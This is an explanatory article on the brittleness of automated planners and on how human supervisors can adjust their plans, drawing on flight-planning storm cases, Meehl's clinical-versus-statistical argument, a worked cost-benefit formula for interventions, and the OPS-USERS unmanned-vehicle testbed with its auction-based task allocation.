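# Automation brittleness and human adjustment of automated plans

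## What are supervisory control and automation brittleness?

Automated planners are programs that compute plans, such as aircraft routes, schedules for groups of drones or task assignments for crews. They search far more possibilities than a person could, and faster. Their best-known weakness is brittleness, a tendency to perform well in the situations their designers modelled and badly in others. Since at least the early 1990s, engineers have proposed keeping a person in charge who can change the plan, or the goals behind it, when the planner goes wrong.

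A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio illustrates the problem. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, built the case from real weather data for an experiment with airline pilots. The aircraft is two minutes into its flight and can climb no higher than 33,000 feet. Thunderstorms with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet are scattered ahead, and one of the 43,000-foot cells is directly on the planned route. A planning program proposes a route to the east, which passes between two large, severe storm cells. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could grow together. The program has no means of allowing for this and computes its route as though the forecast were certain.

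### How the planner chose its route

A planner ranks plans using a formula called an objective function. The flight planner used a very simple one that ranked shorter routes higher. A planner also needs constraints, which are conditions that every acceptable plan must meet. Users of the flight planner could set the destination, the maximum turbulence and the maximum precipitation. The program then had to find the shortest route that met all of these constraints.

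With the default limits of no turbulence and no precipitation, the program returned the eastern route. When a user allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it returned a route to the west, which Layton and colleagues considered much better. The stricter limits produced the more dangerous route because they applied to the predicted weather, and the forecast showed smooth, dry air in the gap between the storms. If the search worked as described, the western route can't have been longer than the eastern one, because loosening a limit only adds routes to choose from.

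Real constraints are often less firm than a program makes them. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer account of the same research by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, separates constraints that nobody can waive from those that people sometimes do. An aircraft cannot land on a runway that is too short. But although 33,000 feet was reserved for eastbound traffic over the continental United States, controllers might let a westbound aircraft use it if nobody was coming the other way. A planning program that always enforces the eastbound rule will discard some good routes.

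Most planning problems also involve more than one goal. Designers then give each goal a weight, a number that says how much it counts in the objective function. Suppose a planner looks for the route with the lowest cost, where

cost = (1 × miles flown) + (w × minutes spent near a forecast storm)

and suppose it has two candidates. Route A is 800 miles long and spends 15 minutes near a storm, while Route B is 860 miles long and stays clear. If w is 2, Route A costs 830 and Route B costs 860, so the planner picks A. If w is 5, Route A costs 875 and the planner picks B. The choice flips when w passes 4. Nothing about the weather has changed, only somebody's view of how many extra miles a minute near a storm is worth. And no value of w puts into the formula the chance that the 15 minutes will turn out to be 40.

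Smith and colleagues considered this formula even harder to write down than the constraints. Safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort all matter in choosing a route, and they found it unclear how experienced human planners trade them off against each other.

### What the supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person called the supervisor sets goals, monitors and intervenes while automation handles moment-to-moment control. In the flight-planning case, the supervisor is a pilot, or a dispatcher on the ground, who sets the limits, looks at the route the planner returns and decides whether to fly it.

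*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes a simulated command centre in which one operator oversees three unmanned aircraft, one of them armed, and an unmanned boat. The operator identifies targets, marks areas to search, approves weapon launches and accepts or rejects new schedules, but does not steer the vehicles. The planner sends the vehicles a prioritized list of tasks, which they divide among themselves. Because targets move and new tasks appear, much of the work is replanning, or computing a new plan while the vehicles carry out the old one.

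The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do."

Arrangements differ in how much they let the person decide. The usual measure is a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the version that Clare reprints, the computer gives no help at level 1, a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion, like the flight planner's eastern route, at level 4. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects in time. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting. The person learns of the action afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only if the computer's program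 provides for it at level 9. At level 10 the computer ignores the person entirely.

### What counts as brittleness

David Woods, an emeritus professor at Ohio State University, has given the most exact definition of brittleness. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) describes it as a rapid fall-off or collapse of performance when events push a system beyond the boundaries of what it can handle.

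As a situation moves further from the ones the designers modelled, the quality of a brittle planner's plans stays high at first and then drops steeply.

Ordinary inaccuracy would lower the whole line a little. A planner that underestimates fuel use by 2 percent on every flight is inaccurate, but its users can learn to add 2 percent. Random unreliability would scatter points below the line at any distance from the designers' assumptions. If a program crashes on one run in 200 regardless of the weather, its users can run it again. Rerunning the flight planner in the Texas case would not have helped, because the same inputs and formula would produce the same route between the two storms.

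Gradual decline is the easiest of these to confuse with brittleness, since in both cases a planner gets worse as conditions change. For example, a planner's routes might become slightly less efficient with each hour that its wind forecast ages. A supervisor who compares predicted and actual fuel use can notice this trend and ask for a fresh forecast in time, but the steep drop of a brittle planner has no such trend to notice.

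In another case from Layton and colleagues' experiment, a flight from the Portland area to Northbrook, the same program recommended a route around the north of a line of thunderstorms. This route also ran close to the predicted storm, and the program again did not account for forecast error, but the researchers judged the route reasonable. The flaw was present on both flights but caused a problem only over Texas, where the storms were positioned so that a modest forecast error could put the aircraft in serious trouble. A supervisor who had watched the program succeed on a hundred flights like the Portland one would have had good reason to trust it on the next such flight, but hardly any evidence of how it would perform on the Texas flight.

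Researchers do not always use "brittle" in its strict sense, though. Layton and colleagues call the planner's performance brittle based on one poor suggestion, in a case they chose because the suggestion was poor. The case shows that the planner fails outside its model, but not how steeply its performance drops. Measuring that would take a series of cases that depart further and further from the model.

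Brittleness can arise even when designers foresee a problem. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) lists four causes: designers may fail to anticipate a scenario, fail to predict how their system will behave in it, make mistakes in building the system, or deliberately simplify the problem to save money or time or because the technology allows nothing better. The storm case seems to be an example of the last cause. Smith and colleagues knew what was missing, since they wrote that a proper description of the flight-planning problem must include the uncertainty of the weather forecast. Layton and colleagues thought that no feasible method yet existed for reasoning adequately about such uncertain events. It is therefore safer to define brittleness by what designers modelled than by what they foresaw.

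### Where the word comes from

The term "brittle" came to this field from artificial intelligence. In the 1980s engineers were building expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. Such a program could do impressively well on the cases its rules covered but produce nonsense on a case just outside them, and "brittle" became the common word for this. Layton and colleagues, who still put the word in quotation marks in 1994, extended it to optimization programs, which search for the plan with the best score. Expert systems and optimizers work very differently, but both contain a necessarily incomplete model of the world.

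Research on unmanned vehicles then shifted the emphasis to priorities that change during a mission. Clare wrote his thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people supervise automated systems. He calls optimization algorithms "notoriously 'brittle'" because they can account for only the measurable variables that designers judged critical at the outset. He is particularly concerned with objective functions whose variables and weights stay fixed while the mission changes. The planner may then produce a bad plan even with accurate information about the world, because it is optimizing for outdated priorities. In an earlier experiment that Clare describes, about 35 percent of participants were frustrated with the planner, and one complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do."

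That complaint suggests a second way for a planner to be brittle, though it does not prove that the planner's schedules were bad, since the participant's priorities may have been worse. The planner's weights can be wrong for an operator whose orders have just changed. The failure over Texas was different because the program represented the weather incorrectly, and better weights would at most have hidden that fault.

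Woods also sat on the committee for the dissertation that the flight-planning experiment came from. He later wrote more about whole organizations than single programs, and about what happens when a system reaches the edge of its competence. Some systems fail at that point, while others can extend their performance, a capacity Woods calls graceful extensibility. In *Dr. David D. Woods*, an interview in Increment, he gives the early response to COVID-19 as an example. Existing guidelines called for an aggressive response to low blood oxygen, but nobody could be sure that putting patients on ventilators quickly was right for a new disease, and health care workers had to learn what to do as they went. He says a system that cannot extend its performance in this way will end in "a brittle collapse."

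### Robustness, and the supervisor's part in it

Woods (2015) sorts the meanings of "resilience" into four groups, with robustness in one and graceful extensibility in another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts* explains that a robust system keeps working as intended, while an extensible one stretches to meet new needs. Woods does not treat "robust" as the opposite of "brittle", although people often do.

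For a planner with a supervisor, it is more useful to define robustness broadly, as the ability of the whole system, including the person, to keep performing acceptably when conditions differ from what anyone expected. This definition includes the system's ability to stretch, because the person may be the part that stretches. Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post on Woods's ideas, describes how the people inside a system make changes to get it working again when it meets a kind of trouble that its design does not cover.

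On this definition, a robust system can contain a brittle planner. If the pilot looks at the eastern route, doubts the forecast and flies west, the flight succeeds even though the planner failed. Smith et al. call the person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for brittle software, but the person adds no protection if they accept the eastern route. The system's performance has to be acceptable but need not be the best possible. In another of the experiment's cases, a detour south of a storm took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3 percent more fuel than the northern one, but the researchers still counted it as acceptable.

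Whether a supervisor notices a bad plan depends partly on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. Mica Endsley, a human-factors engineer, calls these three levels perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a supervisor might see storm cells on the display, understand that the route runs between them, and anticipate that the gap may close.

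It also depends on the supervisor having time to look. Researchers often measure workload as utilization, the share of time a supervisor is busy with tasks. A supervisor who is busy for 12 minutes of a 20-minute mission has a utilization of 60 percent.

A supervisor with plenty of time can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it enough. Clare links this bias to situations in which people cannot tell how the program reached its answer or whether the answer is good, especially when they are short of time.

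## Why might letting people change a plan make the system more robust?

The usual argument is short. Planners are brittle and people are adaptable, so a planner with a supervisor who can change its plans should be more robust than the planner alone. But the conclusion only follows if five premises are all true:

1. Designers leave some variables out of the planner and fix its weights in advance.
2. What they left out sometimes decides which plan is best.
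3. The supervisor knows something relevant that the planner's model lacks.
4. The supervisor notices a bad plan in time and makes the right change.
5. The gains from good changes exceed the harm done by needless ones.

The first premise is true of practically every planner. The others depend on the job, the supervisor and the time available.

### What designers leave out

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes the planner behind the simulated command centre in Clare's thesis. The planner keeps a map of how likely each part of the search area is to contain an undiscovered target, and updates it as the vehicles search. This models some uncertainty, but the planner makes no allowance for targets that react to the vehicles hunting them, vehicles that break down or tasks that go wrong. It plans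 searches only four waypoints ahead, because the computation grows exponentially with path length and the planner runs once a second.

The designers knew about these gaps and could have closed some of them with more time or computing power. Adele Howe, a computer scientist at Colorado State University, and her colleagues made the stronger claim that it is difficult to write down a person's complete objective function beforehand. They had built a scheduler for the US Air Force network that communicates with satellites. *Trading Places*, by Barbulescu, Howe and colleagues, calls scheduling on this network "oversubscribed", meaning that some requests have to be dropped because there are not enough resources for all of them. The scheduler therefore recommends plans even when no plan satisfies every constraint. A person picks the best of them despite the violations, corrects mistakes and fits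 in emergency requests.

In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues report two reasons that Howe's group gave. One is that people's evaluations are probably non-linear. In a simple weighted sum, the third missed contact with a satellite counts as much as the first, but a human scheduler might accept one missed contact and treat three in a row as an emergency. The other is that the algorithm lacks some of the information it needs to make the decision.

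Non-linearity makes the formula hard to write, but a designer who knew how much worse three missed contacts were could include a steeper penalty. Missing information is a more serious problem, because no formula can account for a fact the computer doesn't have.

There is also some evidence that people don't think of their objectives as numbers. Clare and colleagues cite work by Hanson and others, who found that operators planning routes for unmanned aircraft thought less about numerical optimization than about overall goals and tactical objectives. If that is typical, a designer who asks an experienced operator for the right weights may get numbers made up on the spot.

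### When an omission changes the best plan

Most omissions are harmless. Suppose a planner has to choose between two routes. The tight route passes close to a storm, and takes 60 minutes if the storm holds its position but 120 if it moves. The wide route always takes 70 minutes. If q is the probability that the storm moves, then

average time on the tight route = 60 × (1 − q) + 120 × q = 60 + 60q

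The wide route is better when 60 + 60q is more than 70, which happens when q is more than 1/6.

A planner that treats the forecast as certain effectively sets q to zero. It compares 60 minutes with 70 and always picks the tight route. If q is actually 0.1, this is still the right choice, because the tight route averages 66 minutes. If q is 0.3, the tight route averages 78 minutes and the planner's choice wastes 8 minutes per flight. The planner reports a 60-minute route in both cases, so its output can't be used to tell them apart.

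How often an omission matters therefore depends on how close the alternatives are. If the wide route took 115 minutes instead of 70, q would have to exceed 11/12 before ignoring the storm's movement led to the wrong choice. A designer can sometimes work out such a threshold in advance and find that a missing variable isn't worth adding. The second premise is true of only some planning problems, and we can't identify which ones from a general claim that automation is brittle.

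### Meehl's broken leg

The third premise requires the supervisor to know something specific that bears on this plan; the general idea that people are flexible is not enough. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' forecasts with those of statistical formulas.

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an example in which a statistical table gives a 90 percent chance that a Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday. This Friday, he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to almost zero, but the table doesn't account for broken legs.

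Changing the table's forecast improves it when Glotz has a broken leg, but not when the forecaster only has a funny feeling. Suppose we score each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome, counting 1 if Glotz goes and 0 if he stays at home, so that lower scores are better. On the Friday with the broken leg, the table's forecast of 0.9 scores 0.81 and a forecast of zero scores 0. On ordinary Fridays, a constant forecast of 0.9 averages 0.09, and no other constant forecast does better. Somebody who says 0.5 every week because of a funny feeling averages 0.25.

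Recht proves more generally that if all cases with the same recorded data must get the same forecast, and forecasts are judged by their average score, then the best forecast depends only on how often the outcome occurs among those cases. Under these conditions, a person needs information that a well-made formula lacks in order to beat it.

Supervisors often have such information. A pilot who hears over the radio that the gap between two storms is closing has found a broken-leg cue. Knowing only that summer storms in Texas are volatile is useful too, but it is more like another entry for the table, because a designer could have counted how often such storms merge and put the answer into the program.

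In other cases the supervisor has no extra facts but can look further ahead. The operator in Cummings and colleagues' simulation sees the planner's probability map as grey areas on the display. Because the planner is limited to four waypoints, it can neglect a distant unsearched region, and the operator can send a vehicle there. A faster computer would reduce this advantage.

One objection is that supervisors may share the designers' blind spots. Designers often learn the job from experienced operators, and operators often learn it from the same manuals and past incidents as the designers. The display may also show supervisors only what the planner represents. If neither group has thought about a certain kind of failure, letting supervisors change the plan doesn't help much. Recht similarly argues that if new cases turn out completely differently from past experience, neither the expert nor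 the formula can predict them well.

Clare reports Cummings and Bruni's argument that the more uncertain the world is, the more human involvement a system needs to keep performing satisfactorily. This is plausible when the supervisor can get information that the automated planner can't, but much less plausible when the situation is new to everybody.

Still, designers have to list in advance everything that might go wrong, while a supervisor who is there later only has to recognize what did. Someone designing a table to predict moviegoing might not think to include broken legs, but anyone who sees a person in a leg cast can tell that they probably won't go. This argument works well for events whose meaning is obvious once they happen, but less well when the problem is obvious and the right response isn't, as in Woods's example of early COVID-19.

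### Noticing the problem and making the right change

People's knowledge helps only if it comes to mind in time, and the time available varies widely. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes software that helped NASA staff draw up daily activity plans for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Clare's operators, by contrast, may have only seconds, and he cites earlier research in which people under such time pressure often changed their strategies, including how they used automation. An argument that holds for the Mars rovers may not hold for a drone operator with a new schedule on the screen and several other things to do.

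The supervisor must also change the plan in the right direction. In the storm example, this doesn't require a precise estimate of q. A pilot who thinks q is 0.4 when it is really 0.25 will still correctly choose the wide route. But a pilot who thinks q is 0.2 when it is really 0.05 will reject a tight route that averages 63 minutes for one that takes 70. An error is most likely to change the choice when the true q is near the threshold, where the routes' average times differ least.

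Pilots may struggle to learn the better policy from experience. If q is 0.25, the wide route saves 5 minutes on average, but on three flights out of four the storm does not move and the wide route is 10 minutes slower. A pilot who correctly chooses the wide route every time will therefore seem wrong on most flights, and colleagues who judge each decision by its outcome would push the pilot towards the worse policy.

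Meehl's solution was to measure, over many cases, how often experts are right when they claim that a case is an exception. He accepted that an expert might notice something unusual that a table misses, but said that once this had led to a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially." For a supervisor, this means recording each change and working out afterwards how the original plan would have done. That's fairly easy with a storm, since radar shows where it went. It is harder in a search mission, where the change affects which targets the vehicles find and therefore everything that follows.

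Comparisons of expert judgement with formulas give some reason for caution. Recht reports two large reviews. Grove and colleagues (2000) covered 136 predictions. Formulas and other mechanical rules were better by roughly five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, the two approaches were about equal in 48 percent, and experts were substantially better in less than 6 percent. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) found that statistical methods did better in 52 percent of 48 comparisons, experts did better in 10 percent, and the rest were about even.

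These figures don't refute the case for supervisors. Meehl asked about experts and formulas that had the same information, whereas the argument for adjustment relies on the supervisor having more. He also asked about problems with a few possible answers, and considered expertise indispensable for open-ended ones. Drawing up a mission plan is fairly open-ended, though choosing between two routes isn't. A person who replaces a formula is also doing a different job from one who occasionally corrects it. But the reviews suggest that supervisors should be wary of overriding a planner when they have only a different feeling about the same data.

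### When the gains outweigh the needless changes

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

net gain per plan = b × h × G − (1 − b) × f × L − c

Here b is the share of plans that are bad, h is the chance that the supervisor repairs a bad plan, and G is the gain from repairing it. The chance that the supervisor spoils a good plan is f, the loss from spoiling it is L, and the amount of the supervisor's attention used is c. G, L and c are all in the same unit, such as minutes.

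Suppose that 5 percent of plans are bad and the supervisor repairs 60 percent of those, saving 60 minutes each time. Suppose also that the supervisor spoils 10 percent of good plans, losing 10 minutes each time, and that reviewing plans takes no time. Repairs then save an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 60 = 1.8 minutes per plan, and spoiled plans lose 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95 minutes, for a net gain of 0.85 minutes. If the supervisor spoils 20 percent of good plans instead, the loss doubles to 1.9 minutes, for a net loss of 0.1 minutes. The supervisor breaks even when spoiling about 19 percent of good plans.

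A supervisor who repairs most bad plans, and saves an hour each time, can still do more harm than good. There are 19 good plans for every bad one, so the supervisor has many more chances to spoil a plan than to repair one.

The table shows how the result changes with the supervisor and the planner. All the numbers are invented, and G, L and c stay at 60, 10 and 0 minutes.

| Case | Bad plans (b) | Bad plans repaired (h) | Good plans spoiled (f) | Net gain per plan |
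|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 5% | 60% | 10% | +0.85 min |
| More needless changes | 5% | 60% | 20% | −0.10 min |
| Hesitant supervisor | 5% | 30% | 2% | +0.71 min |
| Eager supervisor | 5% | 90% | 30% | −0.15 min |
| Better planner | 2% | 60% | 10% | −0.26 min |

The hesitant and eager supervisors are included because h and f usually rise and fall together. Someone who intervenes at the slightest doubt will catch more bad plans but also spoil more good ones. Training or better displays might raise h without raising f, but telling people to be more vigilant probably won't.

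As the last row shows, if the planner improves but the supervisor's habits stay the same, the supervisor's changes can lose more time than they save. With these numbers, that happens once fewer than about 2.7 percent of plans are bad. This assumes that each repair saves only an hour. If each saved 600 minutes, the supervisor of the better planner would save a net 6.2 minutes or so per plan. Rare but disastrous failures are therefore the best reason to let someone change the plans of a very good planner, provided that the supervisor's own mistakes can't be disastrous too. Supervising also takes time, and in the original example, 51 seconds of it per plan would cancel the gain if we value that time as highly as the time saved.

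The formula also assumes that everyone agrees on what makes a plan bad. Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and others in which six people scheduled unmanned aircraft. The instructions encouraged participants to destroy valuable targets quickly. The plans that scored best on target value and mission time came from an interface that did not let people change the planner's weights. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors and had set their own tolerance for risk.

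The supervisors may have made the plans worse, or they may have improved them in ways that the score left out. Recht uses the term "metrical determinism" for the way a choice of metric fixes which procedure is best. A planner that optimizes the same formula researchers use for scoring has a large advantage, and a supervisor who contributes only by noticing what the formula omits will get no credit. But a supervisor can also defend almost any change by appealing to goals that nobody wrote down. For a fair test, researchers need to choose a measure of success beforehand, and it must be broader than the planner's objective.

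### Building a better planner instead

The comparisons so far have been between a planner with a supervisor and the same planner without one. But an organization could instead spend the money for a supervisor on improving the planner, which it could do in several ways.

Stochastic optimization gives each possible future a probability and picks the plan with the best average result. In the storm example, it would calculate the tight route's average time as 60 + 60q minutes and choose the wide route whenever q exceeded 1/6, with no pilot involved. Robust optimization doesn't need probabilities. In its simplest form, designers specify a range of possible futures and the program finds the plan whose worst case is least bad. The tight route's worst case is 120 minutes and the wide route's is 70, so it would always choose the wide route. This is sensible if nobody has any idea what q is, but it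 wastes time if the storm hardly ever moves. With q at 0.01, the tight route averages 60.6 minutes, so the robust choice adds an average of 9.4 minutes per flight to protect against the 120-minute case.

Designers can also add variables to the model or update it. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, whereas medical risk scores may remain unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years. Updating an outdated score makes more sense than asking every doctor to correct it from memory.

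Faster replanning is another option, and it can make good forecasts less important. Suppose the aircraft can still turn away from the tight route partway through, for a total trip of 80 minutes, and the crew can always detect any storm movement before that point. The tight route then averages 60 + 20q minutes, and the wide route is better only when q exceeds 1/2. Cummings and colleagues' planner can plan for four vehicles and ten tasks in less than a second. But speed doesn't help once the aircraft is in the gap and can't turn round, or when each new plan repeats the same false assumption.

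All of these methods need somebody to have put the relevant possibility into the model. A robust optimizer protects against the futures its designers specified. If those futures don't include the storm moving, it will choose the tight route, just as the original planner did.

A better planner is enough when the uncertainty is familiar, the computer receives the relevant data and the goals don't change. The Texas storms look like this kind of problem, even though Layton and colleagues saw no feasible way to solve it in 1994. Such a planner also applies its knowledge to every flight, whereas a pilot might be tired or distracted. A supervisor can better handle one-off facts, such as a phone call about a closed runway, and changed priorities, such as an order to protect a different area. This requires that the supervisor has time to act and rarely makes needless changes. With learned planners,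 it can be harder to tell which of these situations applies.

Some situations need both the planner and the supervisor. A supervisor who learns that a runway has closed can enter the closure as a constraint and let the planner recompute the schedule for 30 aircraft, rather than working it out by hand. In other situations, neither is enough. Clare reprints Price's chart for dividing tasks between people and machines, which includes a region where both perform unacceptably. If a failure is too unfamiliar for the planner and too sudden for the supervisor, the remaining options are to carry more fuel, leave larger gaps between aircraft, or stay on the ground.

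## In what ways can a supervisor change an automated plan?

A supervisor who dislikes a plan has several options, from rejecting it to taking control of a vehicle. These options suit different faults, and fixing one fault often does nothing about the others. The planner may lack a fact, such as a runway closure, or it may be using outdated priorities. It may also have the right facts and priorities but stop searching before it finds the best plan.

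The main example is OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), the simulated command centre that Clare, Cummings and colleagues used in their experiments. A UxV is an unmanned vehicle of any kind.

### The OPS-USERS test bed

The four vehicles are a fixed-wing aircraft, a rotary-wing aircraft, a boat and an armed fixed-wing aircraft. The three unarmed vehicles search for moving targets, and only the armed one can attack. When a vehicle finds a target, the supervisor labels it hostile, friendly or unknown and gives it a high, medium or low priority. The experiments used simulated vehicles, but Clare notes that people have also used the same displays to operate small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

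The planner schedules four types of task: searching an area, tracking a target, attacking a hostile target and refuelling. Vehicles usually track a target through repeated visits and do other work in between. The planner schedules each return visit based on how quickly the target's position becomes uncertain. Refuelling is entirely automatic, and the planner treats it as a hard constraint, so a supervisor can't let a vehicle run low on fuel to fit in one more search.

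The supervisor chooses which tasks to include in the plan, and the planner assigns each one to a vehicle and schedules it. In Clare and colleagues' experiment, operators could not assign a task to a particular vehicle.

A computer at the ground station works out a schedule for the supervisor to look at, but the vehicles use their own computers to divide the approved tasks among themselves. The schedule is therefore only a prediction of what each vehicle will do. The vehicles can also swap tasks later without waiting for approval, which lets them react quickly and carry on if they lose contact with the ground.

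### How the vehicles share out tasks

The vehicles divide the work by auction, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced it, along with a simpler version in which each vehicle takes only one task. Each vehicle bids the amount a task would add to the score of its own plan. Vehicles choose the tasks worth most to them, then exchange bids with their neighbours. The highest bidder keeps the task, any vehicle that has lost a task chooses again, and this repeats until no two vehicles claim the same task.

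Each vehicle needs the others' bids but not their locations. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about scoring, the auction always ends without conflicts, even when the vehicles have inconsistent information about the situation.

Take two vehicles that can each do one task. There are two tasks at first, A and B, and the supervisor later adds C. The bids are:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
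|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Vehicle 2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |

Before C appears, Vehicle 1 claims A with a bid of 8 and Vehicle 2 claims B with a bid of 7. Their claims don't conflict, so the auction ends with a total score of 15. When the supervisor adds C, Vehicle 2 claims it with a bid of 10. Vehicle 1 could now take B, but it keeps A because its bid for B is only 5. Neither vehicle does B, and the total score is 18.

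The supervisor asked for C, and adding it removed B from the plan. By the planner's formula, the plan improved, because C's 10 replaced B's 7. But suppose B was a search of a valley where the supervisor had just heard of a hostile convoy. The bid of 7 doesn't include that report, and a supervisor who checks only whether C got into the plan will miss the loss of B.

If Vehicle 2 had bid 6 for C instead of 10, it would have kept B, and C would have been left over. Forcing C into the plan would then have lowered the total from 15 to 14.

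The full algorithm lets each vehicle bid for a sequence of tasks, or bundle. This makes the effects of a change harder to predict, because one new task can reshuffle several old ones. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026), a benchmark of several such methods, describes a later variant in which each robot tries a new task at every position in its route and picks the most valuable insertion. If another robot then outbids it for one task, it gives up that task and every task it added afterwards. For example, a boat might bid high for a search near an island because it already expects to be tracking a target there. If it loses the target, the bid for the search no longer makes sense.

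Adding new tasks to a plan also takes computing time. According to *Decentralized task allocation for dynamic, time-sensitive tasks*, an MIT thesis, the standard algorithm has to clear all earlier assignments before it can allocate a new task. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (Buckman, How and Choi, 2018) presents a version that adds new tasks without reallocating everything. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests collecting new tasks and introducing them together, which may mean reaching some targets later.

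The auction is still widely used. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) calls it a cornerstone of the field but names tasks that appear or change during a mission as a primary difficulty. A supervisor who edits the task list creates this difficulty. Besides being faster, partial replanning might suit supervisors because it changes less of the plan they have already checked, though a full reallocation might find a better plan.

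### Approving or rejecting the plan

A supervisor's simplest option is to accept or reject a proposed plan. In OPS-USERS, a replan button turns green and flashes, with a sound, when the planner finds a schedule that scores sufficiently higher than the current one. Cummings and colleagues describe a version with a threshold of 10 percent, and Clare and colleagues describe one with a threshold of 5 percent. The supervisor can also press the button at any time without an alert.

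A threshold spares the supervisor from reviewing every small improvement. Cummings and colleagues note that a planner counts a plan as better even if its score is only 1 percent higher, whereas the people it serves may find both plans good enough. But the alert relies on the planner's own scoring, so a plan that is bad for a reason the formula leaves out can still score high. The green light will then encourage the supervisor to accept it.

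Pressing the button opens a comparison display with three coloured shapes. The grey one represents the current schedule and the green one the planner's proposal. A blue shape between them represents the working schedule, which starts as a copy of the proposal and reflects any changes the supervisor tries. The upper half of each shape is a grid showing how much area the vehicles are expected to search. Below it, three bars show the share of high-, medium- and low-priority tasks the schedule includes. More colour means a better plan, so the supervisor can compare the schedules at a glance instead of reading three timetables.

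The display clearly shows which plan covers more ground, but a supervisor needs knowledge from outside the display to judge whether that ground is worth covering. A supervisor with that knowledge can reject the proposed plan, and the vehicles keep following the current schedule.

Rejecting a new plan helps when the old one is better, but not when both share a fault, which is likely if the same planner produced them with the same formula. Rejection also doesn't change how the planner works, so a pilot who rejected the route between the Texas storms would still have had to change the limits to get a different one.

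### Editing the finished plan

A supervisor can also alter the plan directly, for example by redrawing a route or giving one vehicle's task to another. This works well when the planner has stopped before finding the best plan. Suppose that in a new auction, Vehicle 1 bids 8 for task A and 7 for task B, while Vehicle 2 bids 7 for A and 1 for B. Both vehicles claim A, but Vehicle 1 wins it and Vehicle 2 gets B, for a total of 9. If the supervisor swapped the two tasks, the total would be 14.

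The auction misses the swap because Vehicle 1 takes its own best task, regardless of how much worse that makes Vehicle 2's assignment. Choi and colleagues don't claim that the auction always finds the best result, but they prove a limit on how far it can fall short. A person looking at all four bids can see the improvement immediately. With four vehicles and ten tasks, it would be much harder to spot, and the person would also need to know each vehicle's position, fuel and equipment.

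OPS-USERS doesn't allow this repair, because its supervisors can't choose which vehicle does a task. An earlier system by Bruni and Cummings, which Clare describes, did allow direct editing. Its users, who paired Tomahawk missiles with missions, could let a search algorithm propose a set of pairings and then adjust them by hand.

Human-guided search goes further by having the person and the computer take turns on the same plan. The computer makes small changes and keeps the ones that raise the score, which can leave it stuck. In the auction just described, a program that moved one task at a time could not get from 9 to 14, because the first step, taking a task away from a vehicle, would lower the score. A person can make the swap, and the computer then continues searching from 14. The person can also freeze the parts of the plan that look right and have the computer work only on the rest.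 In a delivery problem, the person might freeze the routes in the north of a city and have the computer search for better ones in the south.

This method suits people who are good at seeing the overall shape of a solution. Clare and colleagues report that when Scott and others tried it on vehicle routing, human intervention improved the results, though some people worked with the program more successfully than others. The method compensates for a weak search, but the computer still scores every plan with the same formula. If the formula leaves out the weather, the computer will optimize the southern routes without accounting for a flood.

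Direct edits also may not last. Unless the program records an edit as a constraint, the next replanning can undo it. This matters little for a plan made once in the morning, but OPS-USERS can usually generate a new plan every ten seconds, so a supervisor could have to make the same correction repeatedly.

### Adding or removing tasks and constraints

Supervisors get more durable control by changing the planner's goals. In OPS-USERS, a supervisor who thinks the vehicles aren't searching part of the map enough can right-click there to create a search task with a priority and a time window. The supervisor only needs to know that the area matters, because the planner has to find a vehicle, a route and a place in the schedule.

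On the comparison display, the supervisor can drag an unassigned task into a large triangle marked "assign". The planner tries to build a new schedule that includes the task, and the blue shape changes to show the result. The vehicles don't act on these changes yet. The supervisor can try several tasks, comparing the three schedules after each one, and then accept the working schedule, accept the planner's original proposal, or cancel and keep the current plan.

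Sometimes the planner can't fit the task in, and the task pops back out of the triangle unassigned. Cummings and colleagues give three possible causes, which are too little time, too little fuel, or vehicles that have room only for higher-priority tasks. A supervisor would respond differently to each. If there isn't enough fuel, the task may fit after the next refuelling stop. If higher-priority tasks have taken the room, the supervisor can raise the task's priority or accept that the others matter more. In the auction example, task C would have popped out if Vehicle 2 had bid 6 for it.

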